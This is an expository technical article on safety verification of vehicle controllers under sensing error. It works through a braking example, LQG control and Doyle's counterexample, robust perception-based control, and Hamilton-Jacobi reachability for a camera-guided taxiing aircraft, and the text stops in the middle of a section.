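# Choosing controllers by verifying their safety under sensing error

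## The control loop, sensing error and what it means to verify a controller

A controller is the program or circuit that sets a machine's motors, brakes or steering, usually many times a second. In a car, cruise control sets the acceleration and a lane-keeping system sets the steering angle. Controllers contain numbers that a designer has to choose, such as how sharply to steer for each metre of drift from the middle of the lane. The familiar way is to try out values and keep those with which the machine does its job best. Another way accounts for errors in the machine's measurements of its surroundings. The designer states how large the measurement error can get, computes whether any error up to that size could lead to a crash, and keeps only the controllers for which no such error could. Researchers have applied this second approach to taxiing aircraft, lunar rovers, drones and racing cars.

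### The loop

The *state* of a vehicle is the set of quantities that determine how it moves next, typically position, heading and speed. A perception system turns measurements from a camera or radar into a *state estimate*, and the controller computes its command from that estimate alone. The command changes the vehicle's motion, and the sensors then measure the new state. The *sensing error* is the difference between the estimate and the true state. Much of the literature calls it perceptual uncertainty.

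Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the observation of a state x as o = p(x), the estimate of that state as x̂ = q(o, e), where e is the error, and the command as u = π(x̂). The vehicle then moves according to ẋ = f(x, u, d), where d is any outside disturbance. They simplify the estimate to x̂ = x + e and limit the size of e with an *error bound*. They argue that this loses no generality because a large enough bound covers whatever errors occur, though a large bound has its own drawback.

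A vehicle's body, sensors, estimator and controller together form a *closed loop*. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes open-loop controllers, which compute their commands before the machine starts, from closed-loop controllers, which compute them from measurements along the way. This feedback lets a vehicle recover from a gust of wind, but it also lets sensing errors affect the motion. If the camera places an aircraft too far to the left, the controller steers it right, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. The size of a single error is therefore a poor guide to its danger, which depends on where a succession of errors can push the vehicle under a given controller.

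The *failure set* contains the states that the vehicle must never enter, such as those where it touches an obstacle or has left the runway. *Verification* is a computation meant to show that the vehicle never enters this set. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it as a proof that covers every initial state and every input signal. For sensing error, this means proving that the vehicle stays out of the failure set until a final time T, from every starting state under consideration and for every sequence of errors within the bound.

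### Two rules for choosing

Let α stand for the controller's adjustable numbers and J(α) for how well the controller does its task. *Nominal performance* is J with accurate sensing or with errors of a typical size, and nominal tuning picks the α that maximizes it. A rare large error affects that choice only if it occurs in the runs the designer uses to compute J.

Verified selection needs a second quantity. Let l(x) be the margin between the state x and the failure set, positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. The *safety value* is the smallest margin over a run under the worst allowed errors:

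V(α) = minimum of l(x(t)), over all times t from 0 to T and all error sequences within the bound.

A positive V(α) means that no allowed error leads to failure. The designer maximises J(α) over only the α for which V(α) is positive. A stricter variant drops J and maximises V(α) instead. Lin and colleagues propose something similar. They choose the parameters with the largest safety margin at a given starting state, or with the largest volume of safe starting states. Computing V requires a numerical method for an aircraft that steers by camera, but only a subtraction for a car that brakes in a straight line.

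### A car braking for a wall

A car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 100/10 = 10 m. The controller brakes fully as soon as the estimated distance to the wall falls to a threshold b, and keeps braking until the car stops. The threshold is the only number that can be adjusted. The sensor may overestimate the distance by up to 1 m. The task is to stop close to the wall, so J is higher when the car stops with a smaller gap under accurate sensing.

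With a threshold of b = 10.5 m and accurate sensing, the car stops half a metre short of the wall. If the estimate is a metre too long, it is 10.5 m when the wall is only 9.5 m away, and the car hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. With b = 11.5 m, the car stops 1.5 m short when sensing is accurate and half a metre short in the worst case. The safety value is b − 10 − 1, which is −0.5 m for the lower threshold and +0.5 m for the higher one.

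Nominal tuning prefers 10.5 m of these two. Verified selection rules out every threshold up to and including 11 m, and 11.5 m survives with half a metre in hand. (The variant that maximises V alone goes wrong here, since V grows with b for ever and the best car would be one that brakes the moment the wall comes into view. It needs a limit on b, or some further demand on the task.)

The car is guaranteed to be safe under every overestimate of up to 1 m, but it stops a metre further back on every accurate approach. Part of this extra distance is unavoidable, because a verified threshold has to exceed the stopping distance plus the error bound. The gap under accurate sensing is therefore always larger than the error bound, whatever the car's speed and brakes. If the task called for stopping within half a metre of the wall, no threshold would pass, and the designer would need a better sensor.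 Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a general version of this result with a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs. A robot whose position measurement may be off by up to Δp stays safe if it adds Δp to the distance it keeps. They also proved that their robots can still reach a waypoint and cross an intersection, because a robot that never moves would be safe but couldn't do its task.

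Only overestimates of distance matter for the collision. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) treats underestimates as a loss of performance and overestimates as the grave safety concern. It proposes a strict bound on overestimates so that a guarantee can assume the full error is always present. The threshold of 11.5 m follows the same approach. Overestimates can be much larger than a metre. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that a 20% overestimate delayed braking by half a second on average in highway scenarios.

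A threshold of 10.5 m can still be a reasonable choice. If overestimates above half a metre almost never happen, and the vehicle is a warehouse cart with a rubber bumper, a bump at 2.2 m/s once a year may be less of a problem than an extra metre at every stop. The argument for the higher threshold depends on failures being unacceptable even when they are rare.

### What a guarantee depends on

The claim that 11.5 m is safe rests on five assumptions.

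| Assumption | In the braking example | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Motion model | The brakes deliver 5 m/s² at once | At 4 m/s², on a slippery road, the car needs 12.5 m and hits the wall even with accurate sensing |
| Error bound | The sensor never overestimates by more than 1 m | With a 2 m overestimate, braking starts 9.5 m from the wall, too late |
| Failure set | Only contact with the wall counts | A following car may run into the back of the braking one |
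| Starting states | 10 m/s, with the wall more than 10 m away | At 12 m/s the car needs 14.4 m |
| Time horizon | The analysis follows the car until it stands, 2 s after braking begins | An analysis that ends after 1.5 s would pass even b = 10.5 m, whose worst-case impact comes at about 1.55 s |

The motion model makes assumptions about timing as well as braking strength. A real controller acts at intervals, so *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) tracks the distance a car covers between two estimates, which is 1 m at 10 m/s and ten estimates a second. For a robot at constant speed and a stationary obstacle, the condition of Mitsch and colleagues reduces to a threshold of v²/2a + Δp + εv, where ε is the longest time between control decisions. With ε = 0.1 s, the car needs a threshold of 12 m, so 11.5 m is no longer enough.

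The example also assumes that the car keeps braking once it starts. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for an automated car's perception system, examines what happens when braking is interrupted because the system briefly loses sight of a stopped vehicle ahead. The shortest interruption that could cause a collision lasted 0.48 s. It began 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle, with the car travelling at 11.11 m/s and accelerating during the gap. At ten camera frames a second, five missed frames are enough. An error bound on distance does not cover this kind of error, because there is no distance estimate while the detector misses the vehicle.

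Mitsch and colleagues note that designers take error bounds from sensor specifications or from experiments. If the bound holds only with some probability, so does the guarantee.

The choice of failure set depends partly on who is to blame for a collision. Under passive safety, as Mitsch and colleagues define it, a collision does not count as a failure if the robot was standing still when it happened. A robot can satisfy this and still stop where an oncoming vehicle has no room to avoid it. They therefore also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to brake. This proof assumes a minimum braking capability and a maximum reaction time for the others, as well as a maximum speed.

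Even with all five assumptions right, the computation is seldom exact. *Reachability-analysis-based verification for safety-critical hybrid systems*, from VALU3S, a European research project on the safety of automated systems, points out that finding exactly which states a system can reach is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every system. Tools instead compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. An analysis is *sound* if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe, provided the assumptions hold. It is *conservative* if it may classify a safe system as unsafe. Suppose a tool rounds the car's stopping distance up from 10 m to 10.8 m. It then rejects b = 11.6 m, which is safe, but it never accepts an unsafe threshold.

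A safety analysis can be very conservative. One of the simpler conditions of Mitsch and colleagues uses the distance a robot travels, whatever its path. Under this condition, a robot driving round a tiny circle at speed 4 for one unit of time must stay at least 4 from obstacles, though it never gets further than about 0.64 from where it started. They replace the condition with one that accounts for the curve. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) warn in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* that verifying under bounds on perception error can also lead to "drastic conservatism", and they let the bound vary with the state to reduce it. This matters when choosing among controllers, because a conservative analysis may rule out the best safe candidate.

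### Why safe test runs do not establish the same claim

Instead of proving the controller safe, a designer could simulate a thousand approaches to the wall. Suppose that overestimates of half a metre or more occur in one approach out of 10,000. With b = 10.5 m, the chance that a thousand independent runs contain no collision is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%, so a threshold that fails verification would usually pass this test. A thousand runs without a collision support a weaker claim: with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 approaches in 1,000 end in a collision, as long as the test conditions match those of real use. Lindemann and colleagues make the same distinction between exhaustive verification and statistical methods that check all but a small fraction of a system's behaviours.

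More simulation runs help find failures caused by rare single errors. They help less when a failure requires many errors in a row in the same direction, because random sampling hardly ever produces such a sequence. In a study of a simulated rover, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 trajectories with random errors from each starting state and recorded the smallest safety margin. The results settled after a tenth of the runs, which would normally suggest that the sample was large enough, but the full set still missed many of the unsafe starting states that verification found.

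One can search for failures more cleverly than at random. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call such a search *falsification*. A single run that ends in the failure set is a counterexample and proves the controller unsafe. A search that finds no counterexample is inconclusive, as is a verification attempt that finds no proof.

Tests can run on the real system without any model of it, while formal verification needs a model and copes badly with large ones, as *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) notes. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) describes this as a trade-off between coverage and realism. According to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), a full proof may be infeasible for many complex systems, but engineers can verify a simplified model. In *A Survey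 of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) give complexity as the reason for looking for failures in simulation instead. In the braking example, a few test stops on a wet road would show that the brakes are weaker than the proof for 11.5 m assumes. Mitsch and colleagues argue that a proof cannot show whether its own model is realistic, so they add monitors that check, while the robot is running, whether its behaviour still fits the model.

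## Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control: optimal designs without a guaranteed margin

The best case for nominal tuning comes from linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The system is linear, meaning its next state is a weighted sum of its present state and the command. The cost is quadratic, meaning it adds up squared deviations from the target and squared commands. Gaussian noise disturbs both the motion and the sensor readings. This is one of the few control problems with an exact method for finding the controller with the lowest average cost.

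### The case for nominal design

The optimal controller has two parts. The first, a Kalman filter, computes the estimate of the state with the smallest expected squared error, given all the readings so far. The second part multiplies this estimate by a fixed set of gains, the same gains that would be optimal if the sensors measured the whole state perfectly. A designer can therefore work out the filter and the gains separately, which is known as the *separation principle*. Acting on an estimate as if it were the true state is called *certainty equivalence*, and in LQG no controller that accounted for uncertainty in the estimate would do better on average.

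Certainty equivalence is optimal less generally once the commands have limits, as they do in any real vehicle. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that it remains optimal when the controller plans a single step ahead and, for longer horizons, looks for the part of the state space where it is still optimal.

The designer's model may also be wrong. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied controllers designed by fitting a model to data and treating it as exact. If ε is the largest error in the model's matrices, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε², because a small change in the gains near the optimum has no first-order effect on the cost. They compare this with an earlier robust method, which protects against every model within ε of the fitted one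 but bounds the extra cost only by a constant times ε. With N data points, ε typically shrinks like 1/√N, so the bound on the extra cost falls like 1/N for the design that treats the model as exact and 1/√N for the robust one.

This is a strong argument for ignoring small errors. For LQG, it requires that some controller can stabilise the system and that the sensors reveal the whole state over time. It also requires ε to be below a threshold that depends on the system. In the theorem, this threshold is inversely proportional to Γ¹¹, where Γ is one plus the size of the largest matrix in the problem, gains included. If Γ is 10 and the state cost has size 1, the theorem covers only errors below 10⁻¹¹, however favourable the remaining factors are. Real systems will usually tolerate far larger errors, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition and its constants are loose. But Mania and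 colleagues point out that the nominal design needs a much smaller ε than the robust one to guarantee stability, and that robustness matters when errors are moderate.

### Doyle's two-state example

With perfect measurements, the optimal controller guarantees that the loop stays stable if the actuator delivers any multiple of the command greater than one half. It was an open question whether any such safety margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies the state, until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed by counterexample that none is.

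The system, or plant, in the example has two states, one actuator and one sensor:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, w is a disturbance of intensity σ that acts equally on both states, and y is a reading of x₁ with noise v of intensity 1. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q weights deviations relative to control effort. The optimal command is u = −g(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with g = 2 + √(4 + q). The Kalman filter corrects both estimates by k(y − x̂₁), with k = 2 + √(4 + σ).

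Now let the actuator deliver m times the command while the filter goes on assuming m = 1. The two true states and the two estimates form a linear system of four equations, whose stability depends on a fourth-degree polynomial. Only its last two coefficients contain m, and stability requires both to be positive:

g + k − 4 + 2(m − 1)gk > 0

1 + (1 − m)gk > 0

With q = σ = 60, the square roots are 8 and both gains are 10. The first condition becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must exceed 0.92. The second becomes 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must stay below 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The full Routh–Hurwitz test, which also checks the relationship between the coefficients, raises the lower limit to about 0.93.

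An actuator that is 1% too strong therefore makes the system unstable. When m is only slightly too large, deviations grow slowly. At m = 1.02, a deviation eventually doubles about every 16 time units, compared with every 0.7 without control. If the controller could measure both states perfectly, the same gain of 10 would keep the system stable for every m above 0.2.

Larger weights shrink the margin, and large enough weights make it arbitrarily small in either direction. With q = σ = 9,600, both gains are 100 and the upper limit on m falls to 1.0001. Doyle remarks that control engineers had often regarded such changes as ways to make a design less sensitive. Even with small weights, the upper limit on m can never exceed 1 + 1/16, or about 1.06, because neither gain ever falls below 4.

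### From the actuator to the sensor

A 1% scale error in the sensor does the same damage. Suppose that the actuator is exact but the sensor reports m·x₁. The controller is linear, so readings that are m times as large produce commands that are m times as large, and the plant receives the same input as it would from an actuator with gain m. There is only one path round the loop, and it makes no difference where on that path the multiplication happens. (With several sensors the equivalence can fail, because a scale error in one of them changes the balance between the readings.)

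In the terms of the braking car, the sensing error is (m − 1)x₁. At m = 1.01, the error is 1 cm when the vehicle is a metre from its target and zero at the target. Few people would reject a position sensor for an error that small. If the sensor instead always read 1 cm too high, the vehicle would come to rest a metre from its target, as setting the derivatives to zero in the equations above shows. Because the loop amplifies a steady error a hundredfold, an error of 1% of the deviation is enough to sustain the whole deviation.

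The example shows that an optimal controller need not be robust. The controller has the lowest possible average cost for its model, yet a model error of 1% makes that cost infinite. Mania and colleagues discuss the example, and it is consistent with their result. Near m = 1 the extra cost grows with the square of the error, but how near m has to be differs from system to system, and no single margin covers all of them.

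This example doesn't show that nominal designs are usually fragile, because its plant is doubly unstable and its disturbance enters both states at once in the same proportion. Doyle adds that stable plants can also have vanishing margins, though his two-page note doesn't include an example. As a remedy, he suggests designing the filter for invented noise instead of the real noise, and this works for his plant. If q = 1 and the filter is designed as if the disturbance entered only through x₂, where the actuator acts, with an intensity of a million, the loop tolerates any m from about 0.52 to 6. However, the filter gain is then more than 1,000, which passes much more sensor noise to the actuator, and the controller is no longer optimal for the noise that actually occurs.

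The average cost of a nominal design therefore doesn't indicate whether the design is robust or fragile. Doyle concludes that LQG designers have to test each design's margins.

### Designing for the worst case

Robust control builds that test into the design. The designer states a bound on the errors and looks for the controller with the best worst-case result within that bound. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) describes two established versions. H-infinity control assumes a bound on the total energy or power of the errors and minimises the worst-case quadratic cost. L1 control assumes a bound on the size of the error at every moment and minimises the largest deviation or command that such errors can cause.

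L1 control resembles the verified selection of the previous section. Suppose a vehicle has to follow a series of waypoints, with a tolerance for each state and a limit on each command. If the designer scales the cost by these limits and finds a controller with a worst-case cost below 1, no allowed sequence of errors can push the vehicle outside its tolerance. For linear systems, finding this controller is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can solve it without getting stuck in a local optimum, and the designer does not need to verify candidates one at a time.

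Critics usually say robust control is too cautious, and the ε² result quantifies how much performance this caution can lose when the model is good. A fixed error bound may also be too optimistic, because sensors can get worse as the vehicle moves into unfamiliar places.

### A camera as the position sensor

A neural network that reads a vehicle's position off a camera image makes errors that depend on what the image shows. They are not Gaussian, and an error may persist for as long as the vehicle stays where it is. Dean and colleagues take a vehicle whose motion is linear and known, and train a map from images to positions. (For nonlinear systems, *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) turns to barrier functions, which restrict how a system may approach the edge of its safe set.)

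Their main assumption is that the map's error changes gradually. Within a distance r of any training state, the error differs from the error at that state by at most S times the distance. A sensor with a scale error of 1% has S = 0.01. For a chosen error limit γ, the resulting region of reliable sensing contains every state within r of some training state whose error, plus S times the distance between the two states, is at most γ.

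The difficulty is a circular one. The sensing error stays small only if the vehicle stays near the training data, and the vehicle stays there only if the sensing error is small. Let R be the largest error at the training states, D the largest distance from the training data that the vehicle would reach with perfect sensing, and G the largest deviation that errors of size 1 can cause under the chosen controller. Then

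distance ≤ D + G × error

error ≤ R + S × distance

Putting the second line into the first gives

distance ≤ (D + GR)/(1 − SG), provided that SG is less than 1.

If the right-hand side is no larger than r, the vehicle never leaves the area where the smoothness assumption applies, and the guarantee holds.

Suppose S = 0.1, R = 5 cm, D = 30 cm and r = 1 m. A controller with G = 4 keeps the vehicle within 0.83 m of the training data and passes. With G = 5 the formula gives 1.1 m, so the controller fails, although it may well perform better when sensing is accurate. Dean and colleagues include this condition in the optimisation, so that it returns only controllers that pass. In Doyle's example G is at least 100, because a steady error is amplified a hundredfold. Since SG must be less than 1, S must be below 0.01, the same 1% that the polynomial gave.

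The value of S has to come from data. Dean and colleagues sample densely around each training state, take the steepest change in error they find, and add a margin because the error might change more steeply between samples. The margin depends on a second smoothness constant, which the samples alone can't establish, because a map with a sharp glitch between two samples would look smooth. Dense sampling also requires a lot of data. With four state variables, halving the grid spacing takes sixteen times as many samples.

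Dean and colleagues prove that for one class of systems the condition can't be relaxed. If G is 1/S or more, some error function with slope S destabilises the loop. For these systems, the condition is therefore no more cautious than necessary when the designer knows only the slope of the error. A particular camera may still have errors of the same slope that act in a harmless direction, and a designer who knew that could use a less cautious controller.

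Dean and colleagues ran two experiments in simulation. In one, the images showed a blurry white circle on a black background, and a linear map estimated the circle's position. In the other, the images came from a dashboard camera in CARLA, a driving simulator. For these images they tried both a neural network trained on about 30,000 images and a method that matches visual features against about 200 reference images. They compared their robust controller with an LQG controller and an ordinary L1 controller over 200 runs. The robust controller kept the system close to the training data, while the other two drove it away until perception and control failed together.

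The L1 controller's failure is the more telling of the two, because that controller is designed for the worst case. However, it assumes that the size of the errors does not depend on the vehicle's position. The bound also has to hold wherever the errors can push the vehicle. The experiments are weaker evidence about real cars, because the simulated vehicle moved independently along two axes, like a puck on ice, and followed a reference path around which the training data had been collected.

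### When more data makes the nominal design good enough

Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, defend the nominal approach in nearly the same setting. Their controller treats the learned position estimate as true. They prove that its extra cost, compared with perfect perception, shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their bound falls like T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training samples and p the number of position coordinates. For a vehicle on a plane, p is 2, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data. Mania and colleagues' bound, for a controller that uses a fitted linear model of the motion, halves with twice as much data.

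The guarantee needs training data from positions spread evenly over a region about twice as wide as the task requires. During training, a controller drives the vehicle to these positions using a second position sensor, which is simple but noisy. Each position must also produce a distinct image, and positions and images must vary smoothly with one another.

A small average sensing error does not guarantee stability. Dean and Recht construct an unstable system with a sensor that is exact throughout its working range except at one point. At that point, and everywhere outside the range, the sensor reports zero. The average error within the range is zero, and a test on random positions would almost never include the bad point. Yet a certain sequence of waypoints, all within the range, leads the system through that point and makes it diverge. Their theorem therefore bounds the error at every position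 in the region, which is why it needs so much data.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Dean and Recht multiply the largest sensing error by the loop's sensitivity to such errors, and require the result to be no more than the distance between the vehicle's normal range and the edge of the training region. This is a worst-case check on a controller designed without regard to sensing error. If the controller passes, the designer can keep it and its better nominal performance. If it fails, the designer can collect more data or use Dean and Recht's robust design, which imposes the same check as a constraint when choosing the controller.

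## An aircraft taxiing by camera: choosing steering gains by worst-case verification

Dean and colleagues could build their safety condition into a convex optimisation because their vehicle's motion is linear. The motion of an aircraft taxiing along a runway is nonlinear, since its sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading. For such systems, the designer usually has to compute the safety value numerically, one controller at a time. Lin and colleagues do this for an aircraft that taxies by camera. They vary the gains in its steering law and look for gains that keep the aircraft on the runway under any sensing error within a chosen bound.

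### The aircraft and its steering law

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, had studied the same aircraft earlier. It is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, simulated in the flight simulator X-Plane on a runway of Grant County International Airport. It rolls at a constant speed v of 5 m/s. Its state consists of its offset p from the centreline, its position y along the runway and its heading θ relative to the centreline. With p and θ positive to the right, the model is

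ṗ = v sin θ

ẏ = v cos θ

θ̇ = u

where u is the turn rate that the controller commands. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m or more from the centreline, which counts as leaving the runway.

A camera on the right wing photographs the runway, and a neural network estimates the offset and the heading from each image. The steering law turns these estimates, p̂ and θ̂, into a command:

u = tan(a·p̂ + b·θ̂)

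The tangent fits a vehicle with a steered wheel. Such a vehicle turns at a rate of (v/L) tan φ, where v is its speed, L is its wheelbase and φ is the angle of the wheel. If L is 5 m, the rate is tan φ, and the expression in brackets is the angle of the nose wheel. Chakraborty and Bansal used gains of −0.74 degrees of wheel per metre of offset and −0.44 degrees per degree of heading, or a = −0.013 and b = −0.44 in radians. If the camera places the aircraft 2 m to the right of the centreline and parallel to it, the wheel turns about 1.5° to the left.

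Lin and colleagues ask whether these gains keep the aircraft on the runway for 20 s, or about 100 m of taxiing, when it starts on the centreline, pointing straight along it.

### Computing the safety value backwards in time

They use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the safety value for every starting state at once. The margin l(x), also called the failure function, is 10 − |p| for the aircraft. The safety value becomes a function V(x, t) that covers the rest of the run from state x at time t.

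At the end of the run there is no time left for anything to go wrong, so V equals l. One short step Δt earlier, the aircraft has its present margin, and it is about to move to a new state whose value the computer already knows. The worst error is the one that leads to the new state with the lowest value. This gives a rule for stepping backwards:

V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V(x′, t + Δt), over all states x′ that some allowed error leads to.

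An aircraft 9.9 m to the right of the centreline has a margin of 10 cm. If it points 0.25 radians (14°) outwards, it moves about 12 cm further out in the next tenth of a second, regardless of the camera's reading. Its safety value is therefore already −2 cm, although its margin is still positive. Each further step backwards in time extends negative safety values to states nearer the centreline.

As Δt shrinks to zero, the rule becomes a partial differential equation:

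min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

The Hamiltonian H is the lowest value that ∇V · ẋ, the rate at which the aircraft's motion changes V, can take over all allowed errors. Where V is smaller than l, the worst moment of the run is still ahead, so V stays constant along the worst-case path and the first term is zero. Where the second term is zero, the aircraft is at its worst moment now.

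The states with V ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*. These are exactly the states from which some allowed sequence of errors drives the aircraft off the runway within the remaining time.

Lin and colleagues solve the equation on a grid with 101 points in each of the three dimensions, or just over a million states. The grid covers offsets up to 11 m, positions from 100 to 250 m along the runway, and headings up to 0.49 radians (28°) either way. Each solution takes at most 2 s on a graphics card. Simulating a separate run from each grid point would repeat much of the work, because runs from different starting states pass through the same later states.

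A grid solution is an approximation. The points lie 22 cm apart in offset and a little over half a degree apart in heading, and the computer has to estimate the gradient of V from neighbouring points. *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence* studies the convergence of such computations and gives examples that can be used to validate other programs. Lin and colleagues call their verification of the taxiing controller exact because a formula gives the worst error at each point. The grid still introduces error, which can go in either direction, so a safety value of a few centimetres is worth recomputing on a finer grid.

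### Fixing the controller first

In its usual form, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves a game between two players. One chooses the commands and tries to keep the vehicle safe. The other chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and tries to make it fail. V is the margin that results when both play as well as they can:

V = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the smallest margin along the run.

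The player who chooses the commands sees the true state and does not need the camera. Adding the camera's errors to the disturbances would therefore make no difference.

A real controller has only the estimate. Suppose the camera estimate puts the aircraft 4 m to the right and may be wrong by up to 5 m. The aircraft may be 9 m to the right, where it urgently needs to turn left, or 1 m to the left, where a sharp left turn is a mistake. The controller has to give the same command in both cases. Earlier images could help to tell the two apart, so the best command depends on all the camera estimates so far. The value of this game therefore depends on more than the true state, and the equation above doesn't solve it.

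Lin and colleagues avoid the difficulty by fixing the controller before the analysis. Once a and b have values, the estimate determines the command, and the estimate is the true state plus an error. Writing e₁ for the error in the offset and e₂ for the error in the heading gives

θ̇ = tan(a(p + e₁) + b(θ + e₂))

The controller's response to each estimate is now fixed in advance, so the command is no longer a free choice and the information available to the controller no longer matters. The only free inputs are the sensing errors and any outside disturbance, which the taxiing model leaves out. All of these inputs work against the aircraft, so the maximum drops out of the formula and leaves only the minimum. This turns a game with hidden information into an ordinary worst-case problem that existing programs can solve.

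The method is this simple because the steering law uses only the latest estimate. If the controller averaged the last few estimates, the state would have to include that average, and each quantity added to the state makes the grid about a hundred times larger. The steering law must also be simple enough for the computer to find the worst error at every grid point. For a neural controller, Lin and colleagues use only bounds on its output.

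The reduction is narrower than the original game because it only determines whether a given controller is safe. A designer who wants a good controller has to propose candidates and check them. Checking 900 pairs of gains at 2 s each takes only half an hour, but a grid over ten adjustable numbers would have too many candidates to check, so the designer would need a search method that may miss the best one. A pair of gains that passes may also be far from the safest way to steer, because no choice of a and b makes the controller use earlier images.

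### Looking for the best controller instead

One way to find the best controller under hidden information is to treat the controller's knowledge as the state. This knowledge, usually called a *belief*, is a probability distribution over the states the vehicle might be in. The controller has exact access to its own belief, so the game no longer has hidden information, but the problem becomes larger.

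*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) describes the belief by an estimate and a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each part of the estimate is and how the uncertainties are related. If all three of the aircraft's quantities are uncertain, the estimate has three entries and the covariance another six. A grid with 101 points in each of these nine dimensions would have about 10¹⁸ points, compared with a million for the fixed controller, so Paudel and Borquez train a neural network to approximate the value function.

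They treat unexpected sensor readings as the opponent's moves, limit them according to the current uncertainty, and enlarge the failure set when the estimate is poor. The solution includes a controller that responds to uncertainty in the estimate. In simulations of a pursuit, a quadrotor and a car, their method nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when ordinary reachability treated the estimate as exact. It was also less conservative than equally safe methods that add a margin for uncertainty. Paudel and Borquez say the work of Lin and colleagues is the closest to their own.

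Lin and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole run, for every sequence of errors within the bound. Paudel and Borquez guarantee that the vehicle is safe with a chosen probability at each instant, and they leave the stronger guarantee, for the whole run, as a goal. They also assume that the true state is normally distributed around the estimate, with the covariance that the estimator reports. A neural network that mistakes a painted line for the centreline violates this assumption, because its estimate is far off and the reported covariance may not reflect the error.

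Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, use one controller to head for the goal, another to gather information, and a third component to enforce safety. Their safety guarantee covers a finite stretch of time instead of single instants. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a sample of past errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) also uses conformal prediction, combined with a reachability value function. In the hardware experiments of Vahs and colleagues, a robot starts with its position unknown and locates itself by detecting its impacts with the walls. Good control under hidden information can include moves made only to gain information, which choosing a and b for a fixed steering law can never produce.

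For the taxiing aircraft, the simpler approach has the practical advantage of producing two numbers in a steering law that an engineer can read. It also makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed within the bound.

### The worst errors for this steering law

The Hamiltonian contains the errors in only one place. Let β₁, β₂ and β₃ be the rates at which V changes with offset, position and heading. Then

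H = β₁ v sin θ + β₂ v cos θ + the minimum, over allowed errors, of β₃ tan(a(p + e₁) + b(θ + e₂))

The tangent increases with its argument as long as the wheel angle stays below 90°. If β₃ is positive, turning right makes the aircraft safer, and the worst errors make the argument as small as possible. If β₃ is negative, they make it as large as possible. With ē₁ and ē₂ for the two error bounds, the worst errors are therefore

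e₁ = −sign(β₃a)·ē₁ and e₂ = −sign(β₃b)·ē₂

(Copies of the paper have "sin" where the formula needs "sign". A sine would make the errors tiny whenever β₃ is small, and tiny errors aren't the worst ones.)

When the aircraft is right of the centreline and heading outwards, turning further right lowers V, so β₃ is negative. Both gains are also negative, so the product of β₃ with each gain is positive, and both errors take their most negative values. The camera-based estimates then place the aircraft too far left and pointing too far left, and each error turns the wheel to the right.

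The two errors affect the motion only through the sum a·e₁ + b·e₂, which can be at most |a|ē₁ + |b|ē₂ in size. This makes it possible to check the result by hand. If both errors stay constant, the aircraft settles parallel to the centreline with its wheel straight. The argument of the tangent is then zero, and so is θ, which gives

p = −e₁ − (b/a)·e₂

A 1 m error in the offset moves the aircraft by 1 m, and a one-degree error in the heading moves it by 0.59 m with the original gains, for which b/a is about 34 m per radian.

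For the original gains, constant errors are also close to the worst case. As long as the angles are small, the aircraft behaves like a well-damped spring. Starting from the centreline, it approaches its new position without overshooting, covering 99.9% of the distance in 20 s. Alternating the errors would not take it further in that time. The original gains should therefore pass as long as ē₁ + 34·ē₂ stays below roughly 10 m, with ē₂ in radians. With offset errors of 5 m, they would pass for heading errors of 8° (9.7 m) but not 9° (10.3 m).

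### The map of gains

Lin and colleagues take their error bounds from a test set of simulated runway images. For an error coverage c, they set the two bounds so that a fraction c of the observed errors falls within them. As c rises, the bounds widen and the backward reachable tube grows. With the original gains, the starting state on the centreline stays outside the tube up to a coverage of 0.9968.

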